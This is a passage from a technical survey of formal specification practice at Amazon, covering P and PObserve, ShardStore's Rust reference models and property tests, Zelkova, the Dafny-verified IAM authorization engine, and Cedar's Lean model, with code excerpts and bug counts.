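It is also unclear who wrote the models. Brooker and Desai credit "the S3 team" without naming anyone or saying whether specialists took part. As of 2026, the P project's page, *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, lists the same Amazon services and offers an AI tool that drafts models from design documents, but doesn't identify who writes or reviews the models. Desai, now at the data company Snowflake, says his former Amazon team built tools that help developers deliver correct services. Product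 engineers may therefore have written most models with help from specialists, but no published account confirms this.

### Checking logs with PObserve

Engineers at Amazon typically write production services in languages such as Rust or Java instead of generating them from P. The code can therefore differ from the model that was checked, a problem the Windows developers had largely avoided. The P team reports that service teams repeatedly objected that checking a design was valuable, but customers received the implementation.

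In 2023 the team built PObserve, which applies P's monitors to the logs of a running system. An engineer supplies the monitors and a parser, which matches log entries to P events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines by time and passes each monitor the events it observes. If an assertion fails, the system has done something the specification forbids. The team's introductory example checks the log of a lock server against a monitor for mutual exclusion.

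Engineers can use the same monitors on the design, in tests and in production, which gives them a reason to maintain the specification after the design is finished. They have to write a parser for the existing logs, and presumably update it whenever the log format changes, but they don't have to add instrumentation if those logs already contain the necessary events.

PObserve covers only part of the gap. It examines executions that have happened, whereas the checker also tries ones that might never occur in a test. It also checks the properties in the monitors, not whether the code follows the model step by step, so it wouldn't report code that no longer matches the model until a logged run broke one of those properties. In the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, a monitor that forbade replacing a newer address plan with an older one could have detected the fatal overwrite in the logs. That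 warning would have been useful in a test, but in production it would have come after the damage. Brooker and Desai don't say how many faults PObserve has found.

### How much familiar syntax explains

Amazon attributes P's success to its resemblance to programming. AWS (2023) promotes it as a way to verify systems "without requiring advanced mathematical knowledge". Brooker and Desai also credit its state machines, which Amazon's developers already knew. This explanation is plausible, and the Windows case partly supports it, since the USB developers chose state machines themselves. But they chose diagrams, which suggests that the structure of the notation mattered more than its resemblance to code.

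Amazon's earlier experience also suggests that syntax is not the whole explanation. TLA+ users had PlusCal, and four of the six models in the 2014 table used it, yet the wider group of engineers still struggled. However, PlusCal may have stayed too close to TLA+, because its expressions are still TLA+ mathematics and its users have to read the results as TLA+ states.

P also had advantages unrelated to syntax that could have increased its use. By the time it arrived, years of work with TLA+ had convinced Amazon's managers that modelling was worthwhile, and a team inside the company developed the language and its tools. The list of services that have adopted P shows that its use is broad, but not how many engineers tried it, how long they took to learn it or how many gave up. A fair comparison of the effort of learning P and TLA+ would need those figures.

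Desai gives two different explanations in the Building Better Systems interview for why developers adopted P. Early on, he says the main reason is that it feels like a programming language. Later he says the reason is "definitely not the language", since state-machine notations had existed for years. He thinks developers need some high-level notation that suits their team, a way to control the order of events, and failures they can reproduce. He also says that writing the model exposes a large share of the bugs before the checker runs, and that any modelling language would have this effect.

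One of the hosts, Joey Dodds, disagreed about the language. He argued that engineers are less likely to write a specification if the notation is unfamiliar, and that those who get an easy first result may go on to harder methods. His argument is compatible with Desai's later one. If most of the benefit comes from writing the model, a notation that more engineers are willing to try is valuable even if it doesn't help them find more bugs.

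AI may reduce that advantage. Huang (2025), in *Lamport Agent*, reports that an engineer at Microsoft's Azure Storage who had previously only watched Lamport's training videos wrote her first production TLA+ specification in five hours with AI assistance. An earlier colleague had needed a month. The comparison involves two people and possibly very different systems, but it suggests that AI could make unfamiliar notation less of an obstacle.

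Amazon still uses TLA+ alongside P. In 2024 Brooker listed Aurora, DynamoDB and EBS among the services using TLA+, and all three are also listed among P's users. His slide on how to reach more working engineers read "I don't know." In 2025, six years after Amazon adopted P, he and Desai still named steep learning curves and the need for specialised expertise as the main barriers to formal methods. They added that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, so new engineers usually have to learn it on the job.

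## Reference models kept by the engineers of Amazon's ShardStore

P resembles a programming language, but engineers still have to learn it. For ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on S3's disks, Amazon wrote the specifications in Rust, the same language as ShardStore itself. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how three formal methods specialists set up the checks and then handed them to ShardStore's engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before.

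S3 splits customers' objects into shards and keeps copies on several machines, so a fault on one machine doesn't lose a customer's data. But replacing a whole machine's contents puts a heavy load on the network. ShardStore runs on each machine as a key-value store, which returns a piece of data when given its key. By 2021 it had more than 40,000 lines of code and held hundreds of petabytes, and its engineers were releasing changes every week.

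ShardStore divides each disk into regions called extents and can only add data at the end of an extent. An index records where each piece of data, or chunk, is stored. When a customer deletes something, the chunk stays on the disk until a background task called reclamation copies the chunks still in use to another extent and resets the old one. Several of the bugs described below involve reclamation.

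### Why the specification is in Rust

The specialists first wrote models in languages they knew: Alloy, Spin and a style of Python from an earlier verification project. They planned to build tools to compare the Rust code with these models, but changed their minds after discussing long-term maintenance with the product team. The code changed constantly, and the specialists would not have considered the project a success if later changes had needed their help.

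Because the models were written in Rust, engineers did not have to learn a new language or translate between the concepts of the model and the code. MongoDB's engineers had to do such translation when they compared recorded executions with TLA+ models. A modelling language would have been more expressive, though, and would have come with its own checker.

Each specification is a reference model that offers the same operations as a component of ShardStore but implements them much more simply. The real index is a log-structured merge tree, which collects recent changes in memory, writes them to disk in batches and later merges the batches. Its reference model is a hash map, an in-memory table of keys and values. Amazon's engineers use TLA+ and P to explore new protocols, but they can't use the hash map for this because it defines the right answers and leaves out the design that produces them.

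### Comparing the product with its model

The main method is property-based testing, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Here the input is a sequence of operations, and the property is that the model and the product agree after every step. A simplified test looks like this:

```rust
fn check_index(steps: Vec<Step>) {
    let mut model = HashMap::new();
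    let mut product = DiskIndex::new();

    for step in steps {
        match step {
            Step::Put(key, value) => {
                model.insert(key, value);
                product.put(key, value);
            }
            Step::Delete(key) => {
                model.remove(&key);
                product.delete(key);
            }
            Step::Reclaim => product.reclaim(),
        }
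        assert_eq!(model, product.contents());
    }
}
```

The `Reclaim` operation leaves the model unchanged, because moving chunks around the disk must not change what anyone can read. The tests run ShardStore's real code on a simulated disk in memory, which makes them fast and repeatable. Amazon runs tens of millions of random test sequences before each release.

Purely random choices would waste most of these runs, because the tool would almost never read a key that it had already written. It is therefore set to choose keys from earlier steps more often. It also favours data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. The specialists tried imitating customers' real traffic too, but it made no difference. They now add a preference only when they have figures to support it, because every preference builds an assumption into tests that are meant to check assumptions.

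When a sequence fails, the tool removes operations and shrinks values for as long as the failure persists. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 kilobytes. The tool reduced it to 6 operations, including 1 crash and 2 writes of one byte each. Engineers still have to work out the cause.

### Crashes

ShardStore keeps recent changes in memory for a while, so it may lose some of them when the power fails. The hash map loses nothing, so the two may not match after a crash, and the specification has to define which losses are acceptable.

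Every write in ShardStore returns an object called a dependency, which reports whether the write has been saved to disk. The first crash property requires that if a dependency reported before a crash that its write was saved, the data must be readable after the crash, unless a later saved write replaced it. A program that never reported anything as saved would satisfy this property, so a second property requires every dependency to report its write as saved after an orderly shutdown.

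Bornholt and colleagues give a short test sequence with two writes, a flush of the index to disk and a crash. Their list of bugs also includes one in which writes didn't wait for ShardStore to save the write pointer, which records how far it has filled an extent. They don't publish the sequence that exposed this bug, but in simplified form theirs could do it:

| Step | Reference model | ShardStore's disk | Key 0 reported as saved? |
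|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 under key 0 | 0 → 3 | Nothing new | No |
| Flush the index | 0 → 3 | The value and its index entry, but an old write pointer | Yes, too early |
| Put 7 under key 1 | 0 → 3, 1 → 7 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Crash and restart | 0 → 3, 1 → 7 | Key 0's data lies beyond the old pointer | Yes |

ShardStore does not read beyond the write pointer, so it can find neither key after the restart. Losing key 1 is acceptable because ShardStore never reported it as saved, but losing key 0 violates the first property, so the test fails.

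The tests also found a much rarer fault, in a planned change to reclamation. ShardStore starts each chunk with two fixed bytes and a random identifier, and repeats the identifier at the end so that reclamation can recognise a complete chunk. The fault occurred when the end of a chunk spilled onto a second disk page and a crash destroyed that page. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk at the start of the second page, and its fixed bytes happened to match the identifier bytes they replaced. Reclamation therefore treated the broken chunk as complete, skipped the new chunk and lost it.

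If exactly two bytes spilled over, the chance of that coincidence was one in 65,536. The tool's bias toward sizes near a page boundary presumably helped it reach this case. The developer found the fault by running the tests locally before sending the change for review.

### Concurrent operations

The random sequences run one operation at a time. For concurrent code, engineers write separate tests by hand, each with a few threads, and a model checker controls the order in which the threads take their steps. Loom, one such checker, tries every order but can only handle small pieces of code. ShardStore's larger tests take tens of thousands of steps, and some take more than a million. The team built Shuttle, which samples orders at random, for these larger tests and released it as open source.

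The goal is linearizability, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The published example checks a simpler property, that a thread reads back the value it wrote, whatever two background tasks do in the meantime. Loom found that one of these tasks, reclamation, could discard a chunk that the other had just written but not yet recorded as in use. The engineers fixed this by making the other task lock the extent until it had recorded the chunk.

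### The model as a mock

ShardStore's engineers also use the reference models as mocks, which are simple stand-ins for components that the code being tested relies on. Their tests of the layer that handles requests use the hash map instead of the real index. An engineer who adds a feature to the index often has to add it to the model too, just to write ordinary tests for it. The specialists had already chosen Rust when they realised that the models could also serve as mocks.

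In ShardStore, unlike with Amazon's TLA+ models, a code change that doesn't match the model can break the build. Somebody therefore has to update the model, but the update may be wrong. If one engineer changes both the code and the model and misunderstands the requirement, they may both be wrong in the same way. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* says that the team reviews changes to the code and the specification together, which offers some protection.

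### Size, effort and bugs

The reference models are tiny compared with the product and with the code that does the checking:

| Part of the code base | Lines of Rust |
|---|---|
| ShardStore itself | 44,048 |
| Ordinary tests | 19,540 |
| Reference models | 450 |
| Checks of normal operation | 4,860 |
| Checks of crashes | 2,661 |
| Checks of concurrency | 901 |

The models are 450 lines long, equal to 1% of the product code. Together, the models and checks total 8,872 lines, or 20%. The 450 lines understate how much people had to specify, because part of the specification is in the checks, including the rules about what a crash may destroy. Even so, most of the 8,872 lines connect the specification to the product.

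Two specialists led development of the models and checks full time for nine months, and a third joined them for three months, for a total of 21 person-months. Rath's TLA+ specification for DynamoDB took a couple of weeks, but it covered only the design, while ShardStore's checks run on the code before every release.

Bornholt and colleagues list 16 issues that the checks kept out of production. Five involved normal operation, such as losing shards when engineers took a disk out of service and later returned it. Another five involved crashes, and six involved concurrency. Most could have lost or corrupted data, and one could have caused a deadlock. Judging by their descriptions, two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models.

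The paper says that its list covers only issues that reached the automated release checks, yet it describes two of them as found before code review, so the exact count is uncertain. The count probably understates the benefit, because developers reported catching other bugs on their own machines.

### The handover to product engineers

The specialists started with one component, chunk storage, and began training engineers as soon as its model was ready. They chose components whose interfaces had settled, to avoid repeatedly rewriting the models. After seeing the bugs the chunk storage model revealed, the engineers asked for the tests to block releases and began writing models for their own components.

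By the time of the 2021 paper, non-specialists were the last to edit about 1,500 lines of the checks, or 18%. Three engineers had each written more than 100 lines, including crash checks for new features. Four had written new concurrency tests, and reviewers routinely asked whether new concurrent code needed one. In slides from a later talk, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues gave the engineers' share of the model code as 20% and reported that a third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own.

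The 18% figure is a crude measure, as the authors acknowledge. An engineer who only reformatted a line would count as its last editor. The total also includes everything the specialists wrote before the handover, so the figure is a poor measure of who made the later changes. The authors give no percentage for later changes alone, but they report that engineers made almost all updates to the reference models after the first version.

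ShardStore is good evidence that product engineers can maintain and extend a formal specification, but weaker evidence that they could have started one. Specialists had already chosen the method, defined the crash properties and built the tools, and engineers adding features had working examples to follow.

### What the team gave up by not proving the code correct

Passing these tests doesn't prove that ShardStore is correct. Its engineers accepted this because they considered full proof impractical for such a large system that changed so often. Earlier verified storage systems had needed three to ten lines of additional material for every line of code. VeriBetrKV, a key-value store, needed seven lines of proof per line of code, for example. At that rate, ShardStore would have needed about 300,000 lines of proof, which engineers would have had to repair as the code changed. Existing proofs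 of concurrent storage also covered much simpler designs.

The team did use proof for a few small parts. With a tool called Crux, they proved that the code that reads data back from disk cannot crash on any sequence of bytes up to a certain length. In 2026 AWS reported that automated proofs also run whenever engineers check in code to the separate S3 subsystem that looks up objects.

None of ShardStore's checks combines crashes with concurrency, because the team found no effective way to automate this. This is the largest gap in the checks, since real machines usually crash while handling several requests. The tests also don't cover full disks, because the reference model is a hash map with no disk overhead, so it can't help distinguish a leak of disk space from a test that wrote too much. In 2021 the team was still working on checks for the code that parses and routes requests.

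Random tests can also fail to reach code they are supposed to cover. An engineer had added a cache to one component, but the tests made it so large that they rarely reached the code for a missing entry. A later change put a bug in that code, and a human reviewer caught it. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. The team now measures which lines the tests reach.

The 2021 ShardStore paper reported no known bug that had slipped past the checks into production, though it couldn't rule one out. AWS claims in a blog post that the approach gives "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof. The paper's evidence doesn't support that claim, because nobody has proved ShardStore correct and counted the bugs that the tests missed.

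### Whether the practice lasted and spread

In All Things Distributed's *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (2023), Andy Warfield, a senior S3 engineer and one of the paper's authors, reported that engineers without doctorates in verification were helping to maintain the specification, that the tools ran on every change, and that the practice had continued as new engineers joined. He gave no new figures. Brooker and Desai list property-based testing among the methods that many experienced developers don't know when they join AWS, so new engineers probably still need training.

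The method also spread to Mountpoint, an open-source program that presents S3 data as ordinary files. S3 allows names that a file system doesn't, such as names ending in a slash. According to AWS's *The inside story on Mountpoint for Amazon S3*, the public code includes an executable specification of how the program converts these names, and automated checks continually compare the program with that specification.

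The largest successor is a reference model of S3's public interface, which has 96 operations. Jaber, Jin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ShardStore, describe it in *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services* (2026). They wrote it in Java because most of the service's code follows the same standards. They expect the engineers responsible for each service to know the model and extend it before the service changes, but they don't report how much of the model those engineers have written.

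S3 was almost twenty years old, so the people writing the model had to establish what it already did. When the model and the service disagree, either could be wrong. They also couldn't use the service as the specification, because two correct versions may behave differently. If a request names a nonexistent bucket and also contains an invalid part number, one version may report the missing bucket and another the invalid number. The model allows both, but the tool determines which error each version returns and requires it to stay consistent, since customers' programs may depend on it.

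Jaber and colleagues count 372 issues that the model kept out of production, 46 of them severe. Of the 372, 171 were in S3 Express One Zone, a new version of the service that Amazon launched in 2023, and 92 were in a rewrite of the code that receives requests. The project's other automated tests had missed all 92, which is more direct evidence that a model adds value than the ShardStore paper provides.

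The team stopped using random sequences with this model. In one trial, 28,457 random requests covered only 9,040 distinct situations. The team now groups inputs that should produce the same behaviour into categories, such as bucket names that are too long, and uses a solver to list the possible combinations. The operation that reads an object has about 10<sup>25</sup> combinations, so developers choose which features to test together. Some categories follow from the documentation, but others require knowledge of how the service works internally. Engineers still define the categories by hand, and Jaber and colleagues are trying to derive them automatically from the source code and recorded requests.

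## Access-policy semantics at Amazon: IAM and Cedar

Identity and Access Management (IAM) decides whether to allow each request to AWS. As with S3's public interface, Amazon had to recover IAM's specification from the existing service. Customers already relied on IAM's behaviour when specialists began to specify it formally, so the specification had to match the existing program, including its oddities. Amazon developed Cedar, a newer access-control language, together with its formal specification. When Cedar's specification and code disagreed, its developers could change either one, or the language itself.

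### An allow rule and a deny rule

An access policy is a list of rules about who may do what to which resource. In IAM, each rule either allows or denies certain requests. IAM permits a request only if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does, whatever the order of the rules. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give an example about a folder of course files. In simplified notation, the policy is:

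```
allow   anyone     read   cs240/*
deny    students   read   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk matches any file name. Five requests show how the rules interact:

| Who asks | File | Allow rule matches? | Deny rule matches? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | cs240/Exam.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Student | cs240/Answer.pdf | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Teaching assistant | cs240/Answer.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |
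| Stranger | cs240/Answer.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Student | cs101/Exam.pdf | No | No | Denied |

The fourth row is almost certainly a mistake. The author wanted to keep the answers from students, but "anyone" includes people outside the university, so a stranger can read them. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and the error appears only when someone considers a request the author didn't have in mind.

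### How Zelkova compares policies

Some AWS customers wrote scripts to search their policies for suspicious patterns, such as an asterisk in the wrong place. These scripts ignored much of what the rules meant in combination. Other customers tried to list every possible request and found that there were far too many. Amazon's specialists built a tool called Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. For the course folder, the formula is:

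```
(action = read  and  file starts with "cs240/")
and not (who = students  and  action = read  and  file = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
```

Suppose the lecturer also drafts a narrower policy, which lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Zelkova can check whether this policy permits anything that the broad one forbids. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, including formulas about text and numbers, to look for a request that satisfies the narrow policy's formula but not the broad one's. No such request exists, which proves that the narrow policy is no more permissive. Many requests satisfy the broad formula but not the narrow one, such as a stranger's request for `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`.

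This comparison also lets customers write a requirement as another policy, so they don't have to learn a specification language. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university wants people to read course files only from its own private network. The administrator writes a policy that allows reading only from that network and allows all other actions from any network. The requirement holds if the course policy permits no more than this one. The policy above fails because it lets people read the files from any network.

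Real policies also contain conditions on network addresses, dates and encryption, and the wildcards make the problem very hard in the worst case. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. In 2018 it answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds, but returned "unknown" if the solvers ran out of time. It gave only a verdict, and the team planned to add an example request showing the customer why a check had failed.

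### Ready-made questions

Even in a familiar language, the university administrator had to work out the requirement and express it correctly. AWS spared most customers this work by writing the most common requirements itself. For example, the S3 web console uses Zelkova to label each bucket, the basic container for stored data, as public or not public.

These checks can catch errors that are easy to miss by eye. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both appear to allow messages from only one source. The first requires the source to be `mytopic`. The second requires this only if the message names a source. A message that names no source satisfies the second policy, so anyone can send one. Zelkova correctly reports that only the second policy opens the queue to the world.

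Someone at AWS still had to decide what "public" means. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the definition had to be mathematically precise and require no information from the customer. AWS extracts the trusted accounts, networks and users that a policy names, and treats the policy as public if it grants access beyond a limited set of them. Counting each network address as a separate trusted party can therefore make a policy look public. If the solvers time out, AWS treats the bucket as public, which protects the data but can lock out people who should have access.

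A later service built on Zelkova, IAM Access Analyzer, reverses the usual order of specification. SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that the service discovers properties of a customer's policies and then asks which of them the customer intended. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows all requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Access Analyzer summarises it in three findings:

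- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organisation 2 have access.
- Requests from network B have access if they come from organisation 1.

The middle finding is slightly too broad, because the policy denies organisation 2's requests from network B. AWS accepts this because an exact summary would need exceptions, which are harder to read. The customer then marks each finding as intended or as a risk. By 2022 AWS was sending its solvers a billion queries a day, mostly for customers who knew no formal logic. But the method works because access control has a small number of standard questions, and the designers of DynamoDB's replication protocol had no comparable list.

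### Recovering the authorization engine's specification

Zelkova analyses policies, while a separate program, the authorization engine, applies them to live requests. The engine was written in Java, served more than 200 AWS services and handled over a billion calls per second. After about ten years of use, its developers found it increasingly difficult to be sure that a complex change would not disrupt existing customers. In 2019 AWS decided that code reviews, tests and outside security testing were no longer enough. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they replaced the engine with one they had proved correct.

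They first considered verifying the existing Java, but the available tools struggled with its exceptions and changing data structures. They chose to write a new engine in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and to translate the result into Java. Before that, they needed a specification of the old engine. They wrote it by reading the Java code and both the public and internal documentation. A simplified version of its central function is:

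```dafny
function Decide(policies: seq<Policy>, r: Request): Answer {
  if SomeDenyMatches(policies, r) then ExplicitDeny
  else if SomeAllowMatches(policies, r) then Allow
  else ImplicitDeny
}
```

These lines are simple, and most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a match, which depends on wildcards, dates, network addresses and text in many alphabets.

The team needed an executable specification so that they could run it against the old engine. In early 2020 Dafny had no compiler to Java, so they spent about two months writing a temporary version in Scala, which works with Java. They ran the old engine's tests on this version, then compared the two programs on random inputs. Like the ShardStore team, they steered these inputs, here so that requests would often match a policy. After about three person-months, the comparison had covered 83% of the instructions and revealed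 13 differences, which the team corrected in the specification.

They also proved 52 properties of the specification, chosen from documented guarantees or from what users would expect. For example, a matching deny rule always overrides an allow rule, and two asterisks in a row match the same text as one. Besides testing the specification against the old program, they used these proofs to check it against people's understanding of that program.

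### The verified engine and the seven mismatches

The specification was too slow for production, so the team wrote a faster implementation and proved that it always gave the same answers. In Dafny, a programmer attaches a contract to each piece of code, and the verifier checks that the code satisfies it:

```dafny
method decide(policies: List<Policy>, r: Request) returns (answer: Answer)
  ensures answer == Decide(policies.ToSpec(), r.ToSpec())
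```

The word `ensures` introduces what the code guarantees when it returns, and `ToSpec` converts the Java-style data into the mathematical form that the specification uses. For wildcard matching, the specification is a short recursive definition whose running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The fast version is 220 lines long, and 111 of those lines exist only to help the verifier.

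| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs, in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's standard libraries | 1,557 |
| Implementation, in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

The team wrote its own compiler to produce Java that looked handwritten. The people who operated the old engine were not Dafny experts, and readable output let them review the logic and debug it in production. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, the abstract of an HCSS conference talk by the project, notes that many developers working on the surrounding code were unfamiliar with formal methods. The paper's 38 authors include Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, and many other verification specialists, but the paper doesn't say which of them wrote the specification.

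Throughout 2023 AWS ran the new engine beside the old one on real requests, without letting it affect customers. The team began with 0.1% of requests and gradually raised the share to 100%. They found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. In one case, the team had ignored milliseconds in dates to simplify the specification and proofs. They reasoned that milliseconds couldn't matter because a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud. But the old engine did compare milliseconds, so the two engines returned different decisions for some requests.

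Proof alone would not have caught these errors, because the implementation correctly followed a specification that was wrong. The milliseconds case is especially useful evidence because experts had chosen the omission deliberately. They had to give up a reasonable simplification because AWS had promised its customers unchanged behaviour. Few projects can check a specification so thoroughly. The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10<sup>15</sup> production requests before AWS launched it in early 2024. AWS then ran the old engine in the background for another month and found no differences.

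The new engine is about three times as fast. The team optimised it during the trial, proving each change correct, and never saw an optimisation alter a decision. The project took four years, with about a third of the time spent on specification, proof and implementation, a third on the compiler, and a third on testing. Chakarov and colleagues don't give the total in person-years, so the effort spent on the specification alone is unknown.

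As the project grew, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it, and this delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team began measuring how fragile each proof was and rewrote the most fragile ones with more explicit steps. In the text-processing module, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100, but across the project the number of fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4.

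### How several policies combine

The engine also has to combine different kinds of policy, such as a storage bucket's policy and that of the person or program making the request. Specialists later wrote a separate model of how it does this. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read from a bucket in account 222. AWS allows the request only if the bucket's policy trusts account 111 and that account's administrator has given Ace access.

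The new model has Zelkova evaluate the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111, and treats permission for the account as something its administrator can pass on. Simply checking whether both policies allow Ace's request would wrongly predict a denial, because the bucket's policy mentions account 111 but not Ace.

Barnett and colleagues wrote their model so that each line corresponds to a line of the engine's code. They followed the code because the documentation alone was too general to test against it. They also wrote a separate program by hand from the documentation and compared it with both the engine and the model. The unusual cases they found led AWS to revise its public documentation. Recovering a specification can therefore reveal errors in a system's documentation even when the system works correctly.

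### Cedar's executable model

Cedar lets developers write access rules for their own applications, separately from the application's code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, use a small to-do list application as their example. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, are:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal in Team::"interns",
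        action == Action::"CreateList", resource);
```

The first rule lets people do anything with lists they own, and the second prevents interns from creating lists. Cedar combines `permit` and `forbid` rules the way IAM combines allow and deny rules.

Because Cedar was new, its designers could leave out anything that would make policies hard to analyse. The language has no general loops, and evaluating a policy can't change any data. These restrictions allowed the team to translate policies into formulas that a solver can, in principle, always decide. The specialists who built Zelkova had to handle whatever IAM's language already contained, because it had grown for years to meet customers' needs.

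Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the specification. It is an executable model in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a tool that checks proofs a person writes. The model covers three components: the evaluator works out whether a rule matches a request, the authorizer combines the results into a decision, and the validator checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. The team proved seven properties:

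- If any `forbid` rule matches, Cedar denies the request.
- If no `permit` rule matches, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some `permit` rule matched it.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Evaluating only the rules relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating the policy never causes a type error.
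- Every function in the model finishes.

The sixth property matters because Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. If someone misspells `owner` as `pwner` in a `forbid` rule, the rule has no effect and Cedar may allow a request that it should have denied. The validator is there to catch such mistakes. Its proof accounts for most of the proof work:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
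|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total lines | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

Customers run the Rust code, which the Cedar team wrote by hand. The team decided against compiling the Lean model for production because few developers know Lean and the generated C code would have been hard to debug. They also decided against proving the Rust code correct, because the tools for this couldn't handle enough of the language, so they test it against the model instead. IAM's engine therefore has a stronger link between specification and code than Cedar does, though IAM's developers still have to trust their compiler.

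### The move from Dafny to Lean

The Cedar team wrote its first model in Dafny too. The team's October 2023 proposal, *Port Cedar Formalization to Lean*, explained that Dafny's automation worked well for simple properties, such as `forbid` overriding `permit`, but was less suited to theorems about the whole language, like the one about the validator. Someone had to write those proofs out in detail to keep them stable, and Lean was designed for writing proofs that way. The team wanted to switch before the model grew any larger.

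They translated each component's model first, tested it against the Rust code, and only then translated the proofs. The Dafny proof about the validator was about 2,000 lines long, less than half the length of the Lean proof that replaced it. According to AWS's post *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the Lean proof took 18 person-days, and the whole model and its proofs took six months. AWS doesn't say how many people worked on them. In the same post, AWS warns of a steep learning curve, because a person has to choose the right proof technique at each step.

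IAM's engineers ran into a similar weakness in Dafny's automation but kept the language and made their proofs more explicit. They had a reason to keep Dafny, since they needed to generate production code from it. The Cedar team needed only a model, so switching languages didn't affect the code that customers ran.

### Bugs found by proof and by testing

Every day, the team generates millions of policies and requests and compares the decisions of the Rust code and the model. It also tests some properties directly on the Rust code, which is the only option for parts with no model. For example, if a program prints a policy as text and reads it back, it should get the same policy. Disselkoen and colleagues report 25 bugs in total:

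| How the team found them | Where | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Validator | 4 |
| Comparison with the model | Evaluator and authorizer | 6 |
| Comparison with the model | Validator | 4 |
| Property tests on the Rust code | Parser | 6 |
| Property tests on the Rust code | Formatter | 2 |
| Property tests on the Rust code | Validator | 3 |

One bug found by proof would have made the validator run forever on certain policies. Random tests had almost no chance of generating such a policy, but Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, so the team could not avoid the problem. But 11 of the 25 bugs came from property tests that didn't use the model. The totals can't show which method is better, because the methods examined different parts of Cedar. In *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, Shah gives different counts, attributing 25 bugs to comparison testing alone and 4 to failed proofs,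 perhaps because she counted at a different time or defined a bug differently.

Some of the ten differences between the model and the code were not errors in the code. In one, the model wrongly rejected a valid network address. In two others, the model and the code used different names for the same function. The most revealing difference was in how they counted the length of a piece of text, which can mean the number of bytes, of encoded characters or of characters as a reader sees them. The developers concluded that the feature would confuse users more than it helped them and removed it before release, an option IAM's team did not have with milliseconds.

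HCSS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), the abstract of another conference talk, says that the team sometimes treated the Rust code as the specification and used it to check the Dafny model before attempting proofs. Some of Cedar's specification was therefore also recovered from existing code, although that code was recent and its developers were available to explain it.

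Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed, including the one that proof caught. The most worrying was an error in how the Rust code implemented `in`, the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The model covered this operator, but the random tests never produced a policy that exposed the error. Several other bugs involved badly formed policies, which the generators could not produce because they always started from valid ones. The team had also found that 35.5% of the conditions in one typical run were just "true" or "false", which tested very little, so they added another generator that reduced the figure to 9.7%.

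### Who can change Cedar's model

Anyone can propose a change to Cedar, but its developers' published rules require the core team and the wider community to agree on substantial changes. If such a change affects a component that has a model, somebody must then update the Lean code and repair the proofs. AWS does not release a version until the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date. A developer who knows only Rust can therefore improve the parser, but adding a language feature requires someone who knows Lean.

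Judging by the named contributors, this person has usually been a specialist. Kesha Hietala, who gave the 2023 talk, had a doctorate in formally verifying software for quantum computers, and several of the other authors are researchers in programming languages or verification. The ShardStore team counted how many lines of its checks product engineers had edited, but no comparable figure has appeared for Cedar. The release rule ensures that someone keeps the specification current, which neither TLA+ nor P could ensure for Amazon's service teams. However, it also makes the project dependent on people with uncommon skills.

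In 2024 the Cedar team had proved only on paper that its translation of policies into formulas was correct. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk by Lean's chief architect, the team has since proved it in Lean, though users still have to trust the solver and the program that writes the solver's input. The team now runs about 100 million comparison tests a night. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* also presents an open-source toolkit that lets developers check how their own policies behave.

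Those developers still have to know what their policies should allow, and research on AI-written policies suggests that this is now the harder part. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write Cedar policies and correct them whenever Cedar's tools find a fault. Given a formal statement of the goal, the system produced a policy that satisfied it in all 221 tasks. In a separate test of whether it captured people's intentions, the system had to infer the goal from documents that people had reviewed. Its policies matched the reference policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same language model wrote policies directly.

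## Memory-safety contracts for C libraries and the Rust standard library

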